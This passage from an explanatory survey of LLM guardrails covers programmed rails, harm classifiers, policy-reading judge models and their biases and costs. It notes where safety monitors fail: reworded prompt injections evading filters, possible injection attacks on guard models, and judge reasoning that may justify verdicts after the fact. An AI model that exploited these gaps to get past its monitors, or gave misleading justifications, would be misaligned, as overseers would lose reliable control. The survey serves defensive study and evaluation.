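Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to avoid using their toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety, and to combine it with a model that has had safety training. They describe their sample applications as demonstrations that need strengthening, and they want developers to test their rules thoroughly before deploying them. Dong and colleagues are more critical, arguing that toolkits like these provide only basic infrastructure and that nobody had comprehensively studied whether developers could build a satisfactory guardrail with it.

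Programmed rules also slow the assistant down. Finding the canonical form, choosing the next step and writing the reply can each take a call to a language model, and each call needs the result of the one before. As a result, in 2023 a reply with the toolkit took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as one without it. The moderation rails can add one or two more calls.

A rule that fully covers a message avoids most of this delay. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a greeting with its own flow and a fixed reply took one call, 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens. The question "What is the capital of France?", for which the developer had written nothing, took three calls, 1.79 seconds and 1,374 tokens. The bank's refusal to talk politics would take less time and fewer tokens than the open-ended questions that people value a language model for.

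NVIDIA has added several ways to save time:

- The model can predict the canonical form, the next step and the reply in a single call. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a matching flow still overrides the model's choice of next step.
- NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* has a setting that interprets messages by their vectors alone. This removes the model's call, but it leaves the choice of rule to the similarity search.
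- The toolkit can start writing the answer while it is still checking the input, and throw the answer away if the check fails. In the example in NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the operator pays for a small number of answers that nobody sees. NVIDIA labels this feature experimental.

### The toolkit in 2026

NVIDIA still develops NeMo Guardrails, but scripted conversation is now one option among several. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines. The older one, LLMRails, runs Colang with all its dialogue flows. The newer one, IORails, is optimised for speed and checks inputs, outputs and tool calls without the Colang runtime. The toolkit's recommended entry point uses IORails whenever the developer's configuration allows it.

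Colang 2.0, a complete redesign that can run several flows in parallel, has been slow to replace Colang 1.0. NVIDIA expected it to become the default in version 0.11.0 of the toolkit, according to release notes preserved in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*. The toolkit has since reached version 0.24.1, but NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still lists Colang 2.0 as a beta and 1.0 as the default.

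The range of ready-made checks has grown much faster. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 36 built-in rails, including regular expressions, yes-or-no questions to a model, validators from Guardrails AI and a rail that passes the text to Meta's classifier Llama Guard. Developers can also write exact conditions on tool calls, such as a maximum transfer of 500, which is a simple case of what policy languages for agents do. But these conditions run only on IORails, while dialogue flows run only on LLMRails. A bank that uses a flow to confirm a customer's identity therefore cannot add such a condition to the same configuration, and has to enforce the transfer limit elsewhere, such as in its own Python code.

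In version 0.24.0 of NVIDIA's toolkit, a rail can explicitly return a decision to allow, block or change the text. Earlier versions inferred the decision from a true-or-false value or a number. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 0.24.0 also list a fix for the content-safety rails, which had counted a check as passed when the toolkit could not parse the safety model's reply.

The software company Red Hat, which now supports the toolkit with NVIDIA, published a tutorial by Rob Geada in September 2026 that contains no dialogue flows. The tutorial starts with regular expressions, but even a longer list of them misses four reworded attacks and blocks four harmless questions.

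Geada's last configuration calls a small classifier trained to detect prompt injection. It classifies 12 of his 13 prompts correctly and takes about 90 milliseconds per prompt on his laptop. He chose the prompts to illustrate his point, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect real attacks. The classifier comes from ProtectAI, whose detector missed most of the indirect injections tested in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

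## Classifiers trained on fixed categories of harm

Word lists and programmed rules cover only what a developer thought of in advance. A classifier instead learns from messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the model until its scores agree with the labels. Developers hope it will then recognise a threat even when the wording appeared in none of the examples.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes some training sentences that show why a classifier can work better than matching words. A classifier can learn that "D3ath to all immigrants" is hateful and that "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail" is not. A blocklist containing "kill" and "death" would miss the first and block the second.

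Classifiers can also be fast and cheap to run, since a small model reads the message once and produces a few numbers. Perspective, the toxicity scorer that Jigsaw launched in 2017, answered in about a tenth of a second and was free to use. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak load at 500 million requests a day.

### From a list of harms to a score

Developers build such a classifier in four steps:

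1. They write a **taxonomy**, the fixed list of harms, with a rule for where each one begins. OpenAI's taxonomy counts erotic writing as undesired sexual content but exempts sex education.
2. People **label** examples according to these rules.
3. A program **fits** the model. For each example the model gives a score *p* between 0 and 1. The usual penalty is −log *p* if the example is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless, and the program changes the model's weights to lower the average penalty. A harmful message that scores 0.9 costs 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes count most.
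4. The operator picks a **threshold**, perhaps a different one for each category.

Users of Perspective often went wrong at the fourth step. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that a comment is toxic on a site with a different mix. If 0.7 is right for that dataset, then on a site where 1% of comments are toxic, only about 2% of the comments with that score would be. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose a threshold for each study without reporting it.

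### OpenAI's search for rare examples

When OpenAI built its moderation classifier, only 0.04% of the prompts it sampled involved self-harm, so finding 100 examples by random labelling would have taken about 250,000 prompts. Public datasets were a poor substitute because they mostly contained short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, and models trained on them did badly on OpenAI's own traffic.

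Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scores a large random batch of real messages, and three methods then select messages from it in parallel. The first selects at random, to keep the training data similar to real traffic. The second selects messages with high scores, which are likely to be harmful. The third selects messages with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain. People label the selected messages, the developers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats.

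The test of the method started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round the model scored 500,000 messages, and about 2,000 of them went to the labellers. A second run picked its messages purely at random.

| Category | Share of random picks | Share of active-learning picks |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
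| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Nothing harmful | 96.57% | 59.54% |

A batch of 2,000 chosen by active learning would contain about 13 examples of threatening hate, compared with fewer than one in a batch picked at random. Active learning also improved the model's accuracy more than random picking did in every category. But its high-scoring and uncertain picks depend on what the model can already partly recognise. If the model scores a new kind of abuse near zero, only the random picks included in the batch can find it.

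OpenAI's auditors checked the labels by reviewing ten messages per category that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%. A random sample would have been less useful, because nearly every message is harmless and auditors would agree with the labellers nearly every time. The developers also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to look for suspicious labels in the half it had not seen.

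A classifier can learn false associations even from correctly labelled examples. Of 21 training examples containing "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the model came to flag the phrase even when it appeared alone. An early version also classified "black women." as hateful. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial sentences that attached the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket", so that neither the insult nor the group was enough for a hateful label. In an experiment without labelled production data, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Some bias remained, and Markov and colleagues warn that the word "gay" can still raise a message's hate score.

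OpenAI built the classifier from a small GPT model, replacing its last layer with eight separate outputs. Five are for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the other three are for the most severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence. Adding a ninth category would require another output, new labels and more training.

### Llama Guard puts the categories in the prompt

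Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that services like these made poor guardrails for chatbots because developers could not change the policies or retrain the models, and because none of the services treated a user's message differently from an assistant's reply. In one of their examples, only the reply is harmful: a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

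Llama Guard is a version of the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, that Meta trained to act as a classifier. Its prompt has four parts:

- an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's
- a numbered list of categories, with a description of what each allows and forbids
- the conversation
- the required format of the answer

The model then generates "safe" or "unsafe". If it generates "unsafe", it adds a second line with the numbers of the violated categories. For the stolen tiger, that would be the number for criminal planning.

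An operator can adjust the threshold for flagging text even though the verdict is one word. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one, and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as the score. To get a score for one category, a developer can put only that category in the prompt.

Meta needed far fewer examples to train its classifier than it would have needed to train one from scratch. Its red team labelled 13,997 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, each paired with a reply from a Llama model, and Meta used three quarters of them for training. Some categories were very small, such as suicide and self-harm, which had only 89 prompts.

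Training also had to make the model use the list of categories in its prompt. Inan and colleagues removed categories that the example did not violate from some prompts. In other cases, they removed every category that the example did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. A model that had memorised the original list would get many of these examples wrong.

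On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's classifier. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's classifier 0.856. Markov and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective. Each classifier mostly did best on data labelled by its own maker's definitions. A high score on the maker's own test shows that the model learned the maker's categories, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will work well for a developer who defines harm differently.

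Inan and colleagues warn that because Llama Guard is a language model, prompt injection might alter its verdicts. They trained it only on English examples and do not guarantee its performance in other languages.

### Images, streaming and a middle grade

*Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's description of the 2025 version of its classifier, lists 14 categories of harm, most of them from a taxonomy by the industry consortium MLCommons. The model has 12 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor. It accepts several images along with text, so it can judge a question such as "How do I make this?" together with the photograph it refers to.

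In Meta's in-house test on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, according to figures on NVIDIA's site. At those rates, if one reply in a thousand were harmful in ordinary use, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Ordinary replies may well be easier to judge than Meta's test cases, though.

In its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team addressed two other limits of earlier guards. Most gave only two verdicts, and most could judge a reply only once it was complete.

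Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others would not. Operators can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). People rarely agree on which examples are controversial, so the Qwen team used models to label them. The team split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one that tended to flag content as unsafe and one that tended to pass it as safe. Each pair then labeled the other half, and examples on which the two models' labels differed were marked controversial. These examples are therefore borderline for two versions of a Qwen model, and may not be the ones people would dispute.

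Which mode scored higher depended on the test set's policy. On prompts from Aegis, a dataset with a strict policy, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive test set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each test. An operator has to choose a mode in advance, and using either one throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard model.

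The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores each token of a reply as the guarded model produces it, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. Training it required labels marking where the harm begins in a reply. The Qwen team cut each harmful reply off after every token and had several models continue the text from each cut. A token could count as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large Qwen model also judged the text up to that point to be unsafe. Without this second check, an innocent opening would count as harmful whenever models tended to continue it with harmful text.

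In about 86% of 813 harmful replies, the first flagged token fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. Judging partial text lowered F1 by about two points on average. It also creates a new risk of false positives. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a streaming check that needs no token-level labels, counts a reply as unsafe if a guard flags it at any point, so a long harmless reply has more chances to be flagged than a short one. Qwen3Guard reduces this risk by requiring two flagged tokens in a row.

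### When the policy changes

A taxonomy contains many decisions that an operator might make differently. Under the first Llama Guard's rules, an entirely supportive reply to a user who talks of self-harm is still a violation if it doesn't link to health resources. A counselling charity might want its assistant to ask first whether the person is safe. Llama Guard 4 has a category for specialised medical, financial or legal advice, but a pharmacy's assistant would find it hard to avoid giving medical advice.

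An operator can often ignore a category it doesn't need, but redefining one is harder. Perspective and OpenAI's 2022 classifier receive only the message to be classified, and the policy appears only in the instructions given to labellers. To change a definition, people must relabel examples and the developers must retrain the model.

This separation also means that the published rule can differ from the one the classifier learns. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling instructions accepted either condition alone. A rude comment that was unlikely to make anyone leave could therefore count as toxic in training, though it did not meet the published definition.

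Inan and colleagues present Llama Guard as a solution to fixed categories, since a developer can write new ones into the prompt. On OpenAI's test set, its AUPRC was 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples for each category raised it to 0.872, above OpenAI's own classifier. Retraining Llama Guard on 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, was enough for it to do about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it.

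These results are stronger evidence that a guard can adapt to a similar policy than that it follows whatever the prompt says. Replacing the categories changed the score by only 0.010, which may mean that the two lists overlap or that the model relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Llama Guard also had trouble with distinctions missing from its original taxonomy, such as between hate and hate that calls for violence. Later judging models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are built to take the operator's own policy as input.

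### Whose judgement the labels carry

A classifier trained on people's labels also learns their mistakes. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined how this affects tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. They used two public collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, both labelled by crowd workers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same statistical model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to web pages.

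In both collections, tweets that were probably in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive", with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and measured false positives on held-out tweets.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
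| About 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, probably because so many of those tweets were labelled "offensive" and the classifier reproduced that label. A developer who compared only the accuracy for each group would have missed the problem. The false positive rates could also understate it, because when crowd workers had wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive, flagging it counted as correct.

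The researchers next ran both classifiers on tweets from outside the training data. The classifiers were more than twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive. In a collection of tweets by users who had stated their race, they were 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by Black users as offensive. The second comparison does not depend on the dialect model. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that both comparisons assume tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects.

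An experiment with 1,351 tweets suggested one cause. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others were also told its likely dialect or asked to think about the author's likely race. All of them answered whether the tweet could offend anyone, with 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. For tweets in African American English, the average was 0.55 among workers who saw only the tweet and 0.44 in each of the other two groups. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

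Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same kind of bias in all of them. The labellers' own attitudes seem to play a smaller part. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089.

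Perspective had similar faults. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of African American English would understand the first as harmless. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many accounts of prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective also gave German text inflated scores.

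Researchers have proposed several remedies for dialect bias. Developers can tell labellers about dialect, though *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompts sometimes reinforce labellers' biases. The same survey describes a method that rewrites a tweet in white-aligned English and marks the original as harmless if the rewritten version is. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov trained a classifier to detect toxicity while relying less on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English with little loss in overall performance.

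Using models to label training data doesn't rule out bias in the labels. Qwen models voted on the labels for Qwen3Guard's unlabelled training data, and the resulting labels matched a set of human labels with an F1 above 0.9. That score measures agreement with those particular people, who may have had biases of their own.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. The company says it is ending the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and it wants to work on other problems.

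Many researchers had come to depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 50 used it to measure the tone of online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate such models. Some researchers used Perspective both to label the training data for a new classifier and to evaluate that classifier, so a classifier that had copied Perspective's errors would score well.

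Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change, but it also gave users no version numbers or record of changes. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, though the text was the same. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. Someone comparing an old score with a new one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for progress in the language models.

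After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat measurements made with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these cannot be used to score new text. The researchers also caution that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including evidence of its biases, while its closed competitors are harder to inspect.

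OpenAI's current moderation service, which is free and has thirteen fixed categories, carries some of the same risks. Developers can call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so its behaviour may change even if their code doesn't. A developer who downloads Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard can keep using the same weights for as long as necessary. Hartmann and colleagues add that the developer must also record the prompt, because changing a category description can alter how the same model classifies text.

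## Judges that read a written policy

A games forum that wants to remove posts about cheating will not find that category in Llama Guard or Perspective. It could train its own classifier, but it would need thousands of labelled posts, and new labels whenever the moderators redefined cheating. OpenAI, which uses such a forum as an example, argues that the moderators should write their rule in plain language and give it to a model with each post. They could then change the rule by editing the text.

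OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends such a judging model for new harms, for harms too subtle for a small classifier and for platforms with few labelled examples. ROOST, an organisation that builds open-source safety tools for online platforms, tested the model before its release, and its chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, praised it for letting organisations use their own definitions of harm. The French company Mistral makes a similar case in *Introducing Shieldstral*. Text that is fine in a tool for security researchers may be harmful on a mental-health platform.

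### A forum's rule on cheating

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two text-only models that anyone can download, with about 20 billion and about 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a policy and the content to judge. The model generates its reasoning and then a label in separate channels, so a program can act on the label without extracting it from the reasoning. The developer can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

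OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which the company prepared with ROOST, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The forum's policy might look like this:

```
INSTRUCTIONS  Return 1 if the post violates this policy, otherwise 0.
DEFINITIONS   Cheat: a program, trick or glitch that gives a player
              an advantage the game's designers did not intend.
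VIOLATES (1)  Posts that explain how to get or use a cheat.
SAFE (0)      Posts that complain about cheaters or report a cheat.
EXAMPLES      "Install this and you can see through walls." -> 1
              "Why is every ranked match full of cheaters?" -> 0
```

Suppose a player posts, "Drop your sword just as the game autosaves and you'll have two. Only works in solo mode." The trick is a glitch and the post explains how to use it, so the correct label is 1. Some players object that the trick harms nobody, and the moderators add one sentence under SAFE: "Cheats that work only in single-player mode are allowed, even if the post explains how to use them." The correct label is now 0, although the post and the model haven't changed.

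Without the second half of the new sentence, the post would fit both lists. The guide advises developers to state which rule takes precedence and to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually". The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but in early tests it worked best with 400 to 600.

The approach comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it to label content under a policy, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. The method still depends on human labels, but OpenAI collects them once, so the forum does not have to collect its own.

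This kind of training seems to help. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models classified each text under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

### Shieldstral's yes or no

Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, also applies a policy that the operator supplies, but it doesn't generate reasoning. It has 3 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory and accepts both images and text. Each request contains an instruction about the context and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question, and the content to judge. The forum could ask, "Does this post explain how to cheat in multiplayer games?"

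The model answers with one token and, as with Llama Guard, the score comes from token probabilities. The model derives these from its logits *z*, numbers that it computes for every token in its vocabulary, using a function called softmax:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Shieldstral's score *s* is the share of "yes" in the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so the sum cancels:

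s = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, because the formula is equivalent to 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))). At the threshold of 0.5 that Mistral used in its tests, the guard flags a post when "yes" has the higher logit. At a threshold of 0.9, it would flag a post only if the gap were at least about 2.2, so it would not flag the post in this example, which has a gap of 1.5.

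*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of about 54.1 million examples. Of these, 45.2 million came from public text datasets, and another 4.5 million included images. The text datasets have conflicting categories and labels, so the team converted every label into the answer to a yes-or-no question.

The remaining 4.4 million examples trained the model to base its answer on the category in the question. A language model rewrote a harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one, such as violence but not kidnapping. The training data paired the rewritten text with a question about the first category, with the answer "yes", and a question about the second, with the answer "no". A model that only recognised harmful text would get one of the two wrong.

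On a validation set with new categories, training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1. Adding the rewritten texts raised it to 84.4, and blending the weights of three versions of the model raised it to 88.7. The original Mistral model answered "no" to every example and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the examples were violations. A guard that flagged every example would therefore have had an F1 of about 77, higher than the 61.1 from training on public data alone.

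Mistral compared Shieldstral with other guard models on public text benchmarks. The table includes averages reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

| Guard model | Parameters | Rules | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Operator's own | 84.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | Operator's own | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8 billion | Fixed categories | 84.0 |
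| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | 4 billion | Operator's own | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Fixed categories | 69.1 |

Qwen3Guard's score, averaged across its strict and loose modes, is less than a point behind the leaders' scores. Accepting an operator's own policy therefore brought little benefit on standard definitions of harm.

Mistral also tested the models on rules that differed from Shieldstral's training categories. On these rules, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the highest F1, at 94.1, followed by Nemotron at 91.8 and Shieldstral at 91.3. Calvi and colleagues built this test with the same rewriting method they had used for training, though with different categories and language models. If the shared method favoured any model, it probably favoured Shieldstral, which makes gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's lead more convincing.

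Shieldstral's performance also varies by language. On English prompts in two multilingual test sets, its F1 score was 91.4, compared with 87.7 for OpenAI's model. On Indonesian prompts, its score was 55.5, compared with 78.5 for OpenAI's model.

### Long policies and exceptions

The rules in Mistral's test are single questions, such as whether a message contains physical violence. Real policies are much longer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the social network Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave general-purpose models different amounts of the policy. The models responded to the policy's wording. Detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

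Given the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. But only about 27 of those posts were harmful, and Gemini's precision was 0.55, so nearly half of its flags were wrong.

Llama Guard's F1 was 0.14, far below the 0.44 of the general model Meta built it from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. This supports the suspicion that Llama Guard relies mostly on the categories it learned in training.

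Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, ran a harder test that included gpt-oss-safeguard. They used language models to help write policies for 1,000 conversations, then asked each guard to list exactly which rules a conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level had about 29, adding exceptions and rules that applied only under certain conditions. The hardest level expressed similar rules through invented concepts, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew about safety.

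| Level of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

An answer counts as wrong if it contains a mistake on any of the 16 rules. If mistakes were independent, a score of 38.6% would mean that the model judged about 94% of individual rules correctly. At that accuracy, it would get about 18% of the 29-rule policies entirely right, but it got only 2.0%, so the length of the list alone does not explain the drop.

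The sentence about single-player cheats is an exception of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply an exception because one phrase resembles its condition, and miss other details that rule it out. So a post that explains how to cheat in ranked matches could get through if it mentions solo mode in passing.

Asking about one rule at a time helped a great deal at the second level. But someone first has to work out which exceptions belong to which rule, and a policy with 29 rules needs 29 judgements for each conversation. Putting several policies into one prompt takes less compute, but according to OpenAI's guide, each added policy causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

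An operator also has to think of every harm in advance. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another such guard, notes that the model may label a risk safe if the active policy does not cover it. The forum's judge, for example, would be correct to return 0 for a death threat, because its policy is about cheats. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps or block too much. In response, the company published policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay, for developers to adapt.

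### What the reasoning costs

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers may prefer one for complex risks. A forum with years of recorded moderation decisions might do better with a trained classifier, at least while its rules stay the same.

Reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product.

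OpenAI limits Safety Reasoner's computing load and the delay for users in two ways. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall screen the content first, and Safety Reasoner judges only what they flag. It never sees a harmful message that the classifiers miss. In some cases, OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. It can still intervene if it finds something unsafe, but the user may already have read the answer.

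ROOST recommends a similar division of labour for its own rules engine, Osprey. Fixed rules such as keyword matches handle the clear cases, and Osprey calls gpt-oss-safeguard only for the ambiguous ones.

Whether reasoning improves a judge's accuracy enough to justify the extra computation seems to depend on the policy. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained copies of the same small Llama model on the same examples, some to write out their reasoning before the verdict and others to give only the verdict. The average F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. An even smaller classifier that gave no reasoning scored 82.90 using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard.

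The small classifier also did better when Na allowed few false positives. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content, the classifier caught 44.8% of harmful content, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which made it hard to find a good threshold.

Na tested only fixed labels, and expects reasoning to be more useful for policies that require several steps. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference on independent rules. On a measure that gives credit for nearly correct lists, the higher setting added 5.5 points when policies had exceptions and 14.5 points when they used invented concepts.

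NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 lets developers switch reasoning on or off. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that, on custom policies, turning reasoning on raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 in a games scenario but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in a film scenario. The average across all five scenarios barely changed. A developer would have to test both settings on their own policy.

### Does the reasoning explain the verdict?

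Developers also value the reasoning because they can check it. If the judge labels the sword post 0 and cites the single-player exception, a moderator can see that it cited the right sentence. But the model may have reached the verdict first and then generated a plausible justification. OpenAI's technical report warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. The company chose not to train the reasoning directly because it believes that understanding how the models reason is critical to using them well.

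The most direct evidence comes from Na's experiments with GuardReasoner, a guard that other researchers had trained to reason before it judges. When Na made it generate its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe to predict the verdict from the model's activations at the end of the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was 0.67 near the start of the reasoning and about the same at the end.

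In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na repeated the first experiment on a guard that also judges images. Fresh reasoning changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images. Longer reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct verdict.

Stable verdicts are weak evidence on their own, because a person who works out the same sum twice also usually gets the same answer. The probe result is stronger evidence because it suggests that the verdict was already present before the model wrote most of its reasoning. However, GuardReasoner learned from reasoning written to support known answers, which may have taught it to justify verdicts rather than reach them. Na did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. GPT-5.5's gains from extra effort on complicated policies suggest that reasoning can affect the verdict when rules interact.

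Even when a model cites specific rules, those rules may not have determined its verdict. Majumdar and colleagues had two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. The correlation between the rules they cited was 0.82 when they chose the same label and 0.58 when they disagreed. This could be because the rules determined the verdicts, or because the models picked rules to fit verdicts they had already reached.

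*ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from that reasoning, because most studies score only the verdict. The forum can run a simpler test by deleting the sentence about single-player cheats and submitting the sword post again. If the label stays at 0, the exception did not decide the case, even if the model cited it.

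## Classifiers built for one severe risk

A guardrail's mistake is more serious when it lets a model help someone make a chemical weapon than when it leaves a few bad posts on a games forum. Almost no users want help making a weapon, but the few who do may spend weeks looking for a way past the guardrail, and one success could kill people. Anthropic argues that such a domain should have its own classifiers, and that their developers should put most of their effort into resisting determined users. The company chose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as the domain for its classifiers.

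The argument depends on the fact that a novice needs many correct answers in a row, and Sharma and colleagues add that such a person usually cannot check them. The researchers illustrate the point with a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. A novice completes a step 95% of the time with an unguarded model's full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Going by the most successful attacker in their tests, they assume that a guarded model gives full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

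0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

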